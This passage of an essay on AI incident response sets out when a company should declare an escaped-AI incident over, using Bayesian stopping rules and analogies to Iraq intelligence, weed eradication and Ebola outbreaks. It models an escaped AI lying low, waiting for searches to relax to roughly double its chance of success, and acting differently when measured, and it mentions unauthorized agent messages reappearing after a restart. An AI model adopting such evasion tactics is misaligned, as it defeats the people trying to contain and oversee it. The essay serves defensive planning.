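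The chance that an AI is lying low can even rise sharply. Suppose the staff began with a 60% chance that the AI was spreading, a 10% chance that it was lying low and a 30% chance that it was gone. After 90 quiet days, the chance that it is lying low would have doubled to about 20%, but the chance that any AI survives would have fallen from 70% to 27%. A quiet period can therefore give a responder good reason to worry more about an AI that is lying low, but it cannot raise the overall chance of survival as long as a surviving AI is more likely than a deleted one to set off an alarm.

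A companion essay, *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, gives the general rule that the present estimate must equal the average of the estimates one might hold after seeing the evidence, weighted by their probabilities. In the worked example, the company has an 88.5% chance of a quiet period, which would put the probability of survival at 9.6%, and an 11.5% chance of seeing a sign of the AI, which would make survival certain. The weighted average is the original 20%. It is therefore inconsistent to treat both a sign of the AI and the lack of one as evidence that it survived.

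The essay illustrates the mistake with the witch trials, which the priest Friedrich Spee knew from hearing the confessions of the accused. Accusers treated it as proof of guilt if a denounced woman ran away, but if she stayed, they said the devil had detained her. Anyone who looked at a single case would see only one of these arguments and might find it convincing. For this reason, scientists write down their predictions before an experiment. Responders could likewise record at the start which findings would make them less worried.

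Real alarms are also less conclusive than the example assumes. If there were a 10% chance of a false alarm during the 90 days, whether or not the AI had survived, the chance that it had survived would be 61% after an alarm. After a quiet period, the chance would still be 9.6%.

American intelligence agencies made both mistakes about Iraq. In November 1990 they had found no organized nuclear weapons program and judged Iraq unlikely to have a weapon until the late 1990s. After the Gulf War they discovered a large hidden program that had come much closer to a weapon than almost anyone expected. By 2002 most agencies believed that Iraq was rebuilding the program, but investigators who searched the country after the 2003 invasion found no evidence that it had tried to do so after 1991.

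The *Case Study* on Iraq by the presidential commission that examined the failure says the earlier surprise contributed to the later one. The agencies at first had reason to suspect that Iraq had the weapons, but they came to presume it. Analysts began to require evidence that Iraq did not have them, and some took contrary evidence as a sign that Iraq was hiding them well. The commission calls the result a theory that "almost could not be disproved".

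Much of the argument was about aluminum tubes that Iraq was trying to buy. Most agencies thought they were for enriching uranium, and dismissed Iraq's statement that they were for rockets as a cover story. Iraq would have said this either way, so the statement was weak evidence. But the tubes also had exactly the same dimensions and material as those in rockets Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. This was much better evidence, because such a match was far more likely if the tubes really were for rockets, but analysts effectively set it aside.

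The commission blames the agencies for not telling policymakers how little evidence they had, not for suspecting Iraq or failing to learn what only a handful of Iraqis knew. The company in the worked example could avoid the same mistake by reporting its 9.6% together with the guesses behind it, especially the initial 10% chance that the AI would lie low and the 80% chance that nobody would notice if it did.

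## When to declare a local incident over

After 90 quiet days, the company in the last example puts the chance that an AI survives at 9.6%. It can search for another month, or declare the incident over and return to normal operation. The better choice depends on the cost of another month's search, the chance that the search would find a surviving AI, and how much harm that AI would otherwise do.

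### When another month is worth its cost

Let s be the chance that the AI survives, m the chance that a month's search finds it if it does, and D the loss that finding it would avoid. Another month is worth paying for as long as it costs less than

s × m × D

Suppose m is 10%, D is $1 billion and a month's search costs $5 million. The next month's search is then worth 0.096 × 0.1 × $1 billion, or $9.6 million, nearly twice its cost. Each quiet month multiplies the odds of survival by 0.9, which makes the following month's search less valuable. The company should stop once s falls below 5%, because a month's search is then worth less than $5 million. If the company finds nothing, s will be 5.3% after six more months and 4.8% after seven, so it should stop after the seventh.

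Over those seven months, the search has about a 5% chance of finding an AI. That chance is worth $50 million, and the search costs about $34 million on average. These figures are illustrative, and the next table shows how much the answer depends on them.

| Change to the example | Further months of searching | Chance that the AI survives at the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 4.8% |
| A month's search finds a surviving AI 5% of the time | 0 | 9.6% |
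| A month's search finds a surviving AI 20% of the time | 7 | 2.2% |
| A month's search finds a surviving AI 40% of the time | 5 | 0.8% |
| The possible loss is $10 billion | 29 | 0.5% |

With a 5% monthly chance of finding the AI, the search is not worth $5 million a month, and the company should not run it at all. But the AI is as likely to have survived as before, so the company should not treat this as an all-clear. It should look for a better way to search and keep its most dangerous systems restricted in the meantime.

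### When the possible loss keeps growing

The calculation so far assumes that D is constant, but a surviving AI may become more dangerous while people look for it. If D grows by 5% a month, the company should search for 13 months instead of seven. If D grows by more than about 11% a month, it grows faster than the odds of survival fall (1/0.9 is about 1.11). Each further month of searching is worth more than the one before, so the company never reaches a point where it should stop.

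Whether an AI could grow this fast depends on its situation. Suppose the expected loss is proportional to P, the AI's chance of succeeding in an open bid for power, and that P starts at 5%. With a growth rate of 0.10 a month, the best pace in the earlier example of hiding while growing, P rises by about 10% a month at first, just under the limit. With a growth rate of 0.5, it rises by about 60% a month at first. If newer models instead cut P by 17.5% a month, the company can stop after three months, with a 7.2% chance that the AI survives.

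D can't grow forever. If it rises by 15% a month but levels off at $10 billion, the company should stop searching after 29 months. If the threat is growing, the company would do better to search harder at the start than to plan for years of searching. With a 30% chance of finding the AI each month, D would have to grow by 43% a month to outweigh the falling odds that the AI is still there.

### Looking for the last weed

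Ecologists face a similar decision when they try to eradicate an invasive plant. They may overlook a few plants, and seeds can survive in the soil for years. In *Optimal eradication*, Regan, McCarthy and colleagues (2006) call certainty that a species has gone "fanciful". Managers often declare success case by case, or once they think the seeds must have died, or when the chance that the plant remains falls below an arbitrary 1% or 5%. Regan and colleagues instead recommend stopping when the expected cost of looking exceeds the expected benefit, and work out how many years of surveys without a find this requires.

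The 5% threshold in the company's case comes from the same reasoning. If the loss were ten times as large, the threshold would be 0.5%, so a company shouldn't copy another's figure without checking that their costs are similar.

The estimates are hard to make. *Using sighting records to declare eradication of an invasive species* notes that managers often don't know how easy a plant is to detect or how long it persists, and instead estimates whether it is still present from the pattern of past sightings. The choice of method can greatly change how long surveys must continue. For bitterweed, Regan and colleagues' approach required three years of surveys without a find, while later methods required 11.

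Sighting records would be a poor guide to whether an escaped AI that can plan is gone. If people used to see a plant every year and have now missed it for several years, it has probably gone. An AI that was easy to detect in its first week could deliberately leave the same kind of record by going quiet. Buried seeds also die off gradually, whereas a stored copy of an AI remains usable until somebody deletes it or its storage fails. Unlike seeds, an AI could wait for inspectors to leave before becoming active again.

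### The 42-day rule for Ebola

People infected with Ebola fall ill within about 21 days. The World Health Organization therefore waits twice that long, 42 days, after the last patient's second negative test or safe burial before declaring an outbreak over.

Governments may want to stop sooner. According to allAfrica's *Uganda* (2026), Uganda's last patient left the hospital on July 16, and the government declared the outbreak over 12 days later, when someone infected by that patient might not yet have shown symptoms. The WHO's regional director defended the decision, but the WHO itself waited the full 42 days and declared the end on August 27, according to Xinhua's *WHO, Africa CDC declare end of Ebola outbreak in Uganda* (2026). No new case had appeared, so the government turned out to be right, but that doesn't show that 12 days was long enough to know.

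Researchers disagree about whether even 42 days is long enough. In *A Quantitative Framework for Defining the End of an Infectious Disease Outbreak*, Djaafara, Imai and colleagues (2020) simulated Ebola outbreaks and found the wait too short, especially when health workers miss many cases. They propose a preliminary declaration 63 days after the last known patient's symptoms began, then 90 days of closer surveillance before the official end. Patients typically recover or die 8 to 15 days after falling ill, so the preliminary declaration would come about one to two weeks later than a declaration under the present rule.

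Hart, Buckingham and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing the timing of an end-of-outbreak declaration*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about two outbreaks in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. They estimated that when officials declared the outbreaks over, the risk of further cases was only 0.12% for one and 0.01% for the other. If officials had accepted a 1% risk, they could have made the declarations 12 and 23 days earlier, respectively.

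Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in how well people were looking for cases. *Exact calculation of end-of-outbreak probabilities using contact tracing data* notes that health workers traced contacts intensively in the smaller of the two Congolese outbreaks, so a shorter wait may have been enough. But the study also gives a reason for caution, because just before the second of that outbreak's eight cases appeared, its model estimated a 96% chance that the outbreak was already over. The later cases may have been bad luck, or the model's assumptions may have been wrong.

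A more serious failure came to light in Guinea in 2021, when an outbreak killed 12 of 16 confirmed patients. Keita, Koundouno and colleagues (2021), in *Resurgence of Ebola virus in 2021 in Guinea suggests a new paradigm*, compared the virus's genes with those in samples from the 2013 to 2016 epidemic. If the virus had been passing from person to person the whole time, they would have expected about 95 genetic changes, but found only 12. They concluded that the virus had most probably lain largely dormant in a survivor and started a new outbreak almost five years after the old one ended. Before this, the longest known persistence was about two years.

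The 42-day rule is a fairly good test for ordinary transmission, but 42 quiet days are almost no evidence about whether a dormant infection remains. The simulations also miss dormant infections, because Djaafara and colleagues assume an average of about 15 days between one patient's symptoms and those of the next, which makes a five-year gap practically impossible. A company that tests its monitoring only against spreading AIs likewise fails to check whether it would detect one that lies low.

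WHO partly deals with this by continuing to watch after it declares an end. Guinea began 90 days of heightened surveillance when WHO declared transmission over there in December 2015, according to WHO's *End of Ebola transmission in Guinea* (2015). The need for this was already clear from Liberia, where the virus had returned twice after the first declaration in May 2015. WHO's *Latest Ebola outbreak over in Liberia; West Africa is at zero* (2016) declared the latest outbreak over and warned that more flare-ups were likely. A company could word its all-clear similarly.

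Unlike the virus, an escaped AI has no incubation period to indicate how many days of silence would be convincing evidence that the incident is over. It may also wait for the search to relax, which a dormant virus cannot do.

In the waiting model, knowing when the search will relax could more than double such an AI's chance of success. The earlier AI, which faces a loss rate L of 0.45 and acts after 1.5 months, has an overall chance of 0.051. If it knows that the search will relax after three months and that L will then fall to 0.1, it does better to keep waiting until P reaches 0.8, which raises its overall chance to about 0.12. Waiting for the relaxation is worthwhile unless it is more than about five months away. A company should therefore be reluctant to announce when its search will end.

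### What it costs to keep an incident open

While an incident stays open, the company pays people to search and loses revenue from suspended services, and its customers may suffer more than it does. In a severe incident, the response itself could do great harm. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* considers shutting down data centers, networks and even power supplies, and warns that a digital outage lasting days could cause enormous supply chain shocks. The damage would continue until responders had made sure that the AI was gone.

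Searchers are also scarce, so a long search for one AI takes people away from other incidents. The stopping rule can help a company decide where to send them. In the example, the next month's search is worth $9.6 million. Suppose a second incident has the same possible loss and only a 3% chance of a surviving AI, but a month's search would find that AI 40% of the time. Searching there would be worth $12 million, so the team should go there first, even though an AI is less likely to have survived.

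A longer search also produces more false alarms. With the 10% chance of a false alarm per 90 days used earlier, a seven-month search has about a 22% chance of producing at least one. Staff who have investigated several false alarms may take the next alarm less seriously.

Heavy losses can also discourage people from reporting an incident at all. During Uganda's outbreak, some officials questioned whether to declare it, because of the damage to the economy. allAfrica also reports that the United States kept its travel restrictions on Uganda after the government declared the outbreak over, which the head of Africa's disease control agency called a double standard. A company that expects months of suspended services after every report has a similar reason not to look closely for incidents.

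The company may also stop searching too early because other people would bear much of the loss. In the example, the first month's search is worth $9.6 million to everyone together and costs the company $5 million. If the company would bear less than 52% of the loss, the search would cost it more than it could expect to save. This is a good reason not to leave the decision entirely to the company.

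### What official guidance asks

NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), the American standards agency's general guide to handling computer security incidents, tells organizations to declare the end of recovery "based on criteria". Its entry for this step lists no criteria and recommends only a report on the incident and its lessons.

Other parts of the guide are more useful for deciding when to give the all-clear. Before restored systems go back into use, staff should check them for signs of compromise and fix the root cause. NIST also warns that if staff search only superficially for other affected machines, an incident can continue indefinitely without the organization knowing. After an intrusion by a very sophisticated attacker whose methods remain partly unknown, the organization may even need to replace the hardware of every compromised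 system.

Much of the work on AI emergencies is about how a response should begin. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report for the research organization RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Their headline recommendations cover detection, escalation and containment. Wasil and colleagues likewise want governments to agree in advance on "triggers" that would activate their emergency plans.

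*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* says that when an AI is working against people, responders should keep each containment measure in place until they have verified that the threat is neutralized. If they relax too early, the danger may return at nearly its original size. The paper also says that a contained AI would probably keep quiet, which would make it very tempting to restore service. This advice is sound, but the paper does not cover verification, so responders still have to decide what would count as confirmation.

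Nuclear authorities have gone further in planning for the end of an emergency. *Arrangements for the Termination of a Nuclear or Radiological Emergency* (2018), a guide from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), sets out conditions that authorities should meet before they declare an emergency over. The IAEA asks them to make the arrangements in advance. It calls what follows a "new normal", which may differ from life before the accident. Nuclear responders have an easier task in one respect, because an escaped AI, unlike radiation, might change its behavior when somebody measures it.

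### A test for the all-clear

A company could reasonably declare a local incident over when it has accounted for every copy of the AI and every form of access, somebody independent has confirmed this, and it has measured how well its monitoring would detect one that was lying low. It should then return to normal in stages and set dates for later reviews.

The account of copies and access provides most of the evidence that an incident is over. In the earlier example, an account that would reveal a surviving copy 95% of the time is worth up to $91 million, compared with $50 million for seven months of searching. If it reveals no copy, another month of ordinary searching is worth only about $0.5 million, so the company can stop. Where staff can't establish whether a machine holds a copy, they can wipe or replace it, which often costs less than finding out.

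Independent confirmation helps only if the second team can make different mistakes from the first. Suppose each team would miss a surviving copy 20% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss it only 4% of the time. If the second team relies on the same incomplete records and repeats half of the first team's misses, both miss it 10% of the time. The second team should use evidence from outside the company where it can, such as records held by its suppliers or by other firms that the AI may have reached. It also should not report to the managers who are losing money while the service is suspended.

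Staff can measure detection power by hiding harmless test cases that are about as inconspicuous as a waiting AI would be, and counting how many the monitoring finds. Success in a handful of tests is weak evidence, because monitoring that misses 30% of such cases would still find five out of five about 17% of the time. Finding 30 out of 30 is much stronger evidence, because monitoring that misses even 10% would find all 30 only about 4% of the time. The company should repeat the tests when AI models improve, and use the result for quiet cases when it calculates s.

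Returning systems to service gradually limits the damage if the company is wrong that the incident is over. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* suggests first bringing systems back in a "safe mode" for diagnostics. When OpenAI resumed its tests in July 2026, unauthorized messages reappeared within about a day. A small, closely watched restart would probably have revealed the same problem with far fewer agents. A patient AI could still lie low until the last stage, so the company should leave the hardest steps to undo, such as disbanding the response team or deleting records, until the end.

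Reviews on set dates let the company consider what it could not have known when it gave the all-clear. At each review, staff would ask whether detection methods have improved, whether anyone has reported unexplained activity elsewhere, and whether an AI like the escaped one would now be stronger or weaker relative to people's defenses. They should decide beforehand which findings would reopen the incident. The company also needs to keep its records of the escaped model for years. Keita and colleagues could trace the Guinean outbreak only because other scientists had kept more than a thousand genetic sequences from the earlier epidemic.
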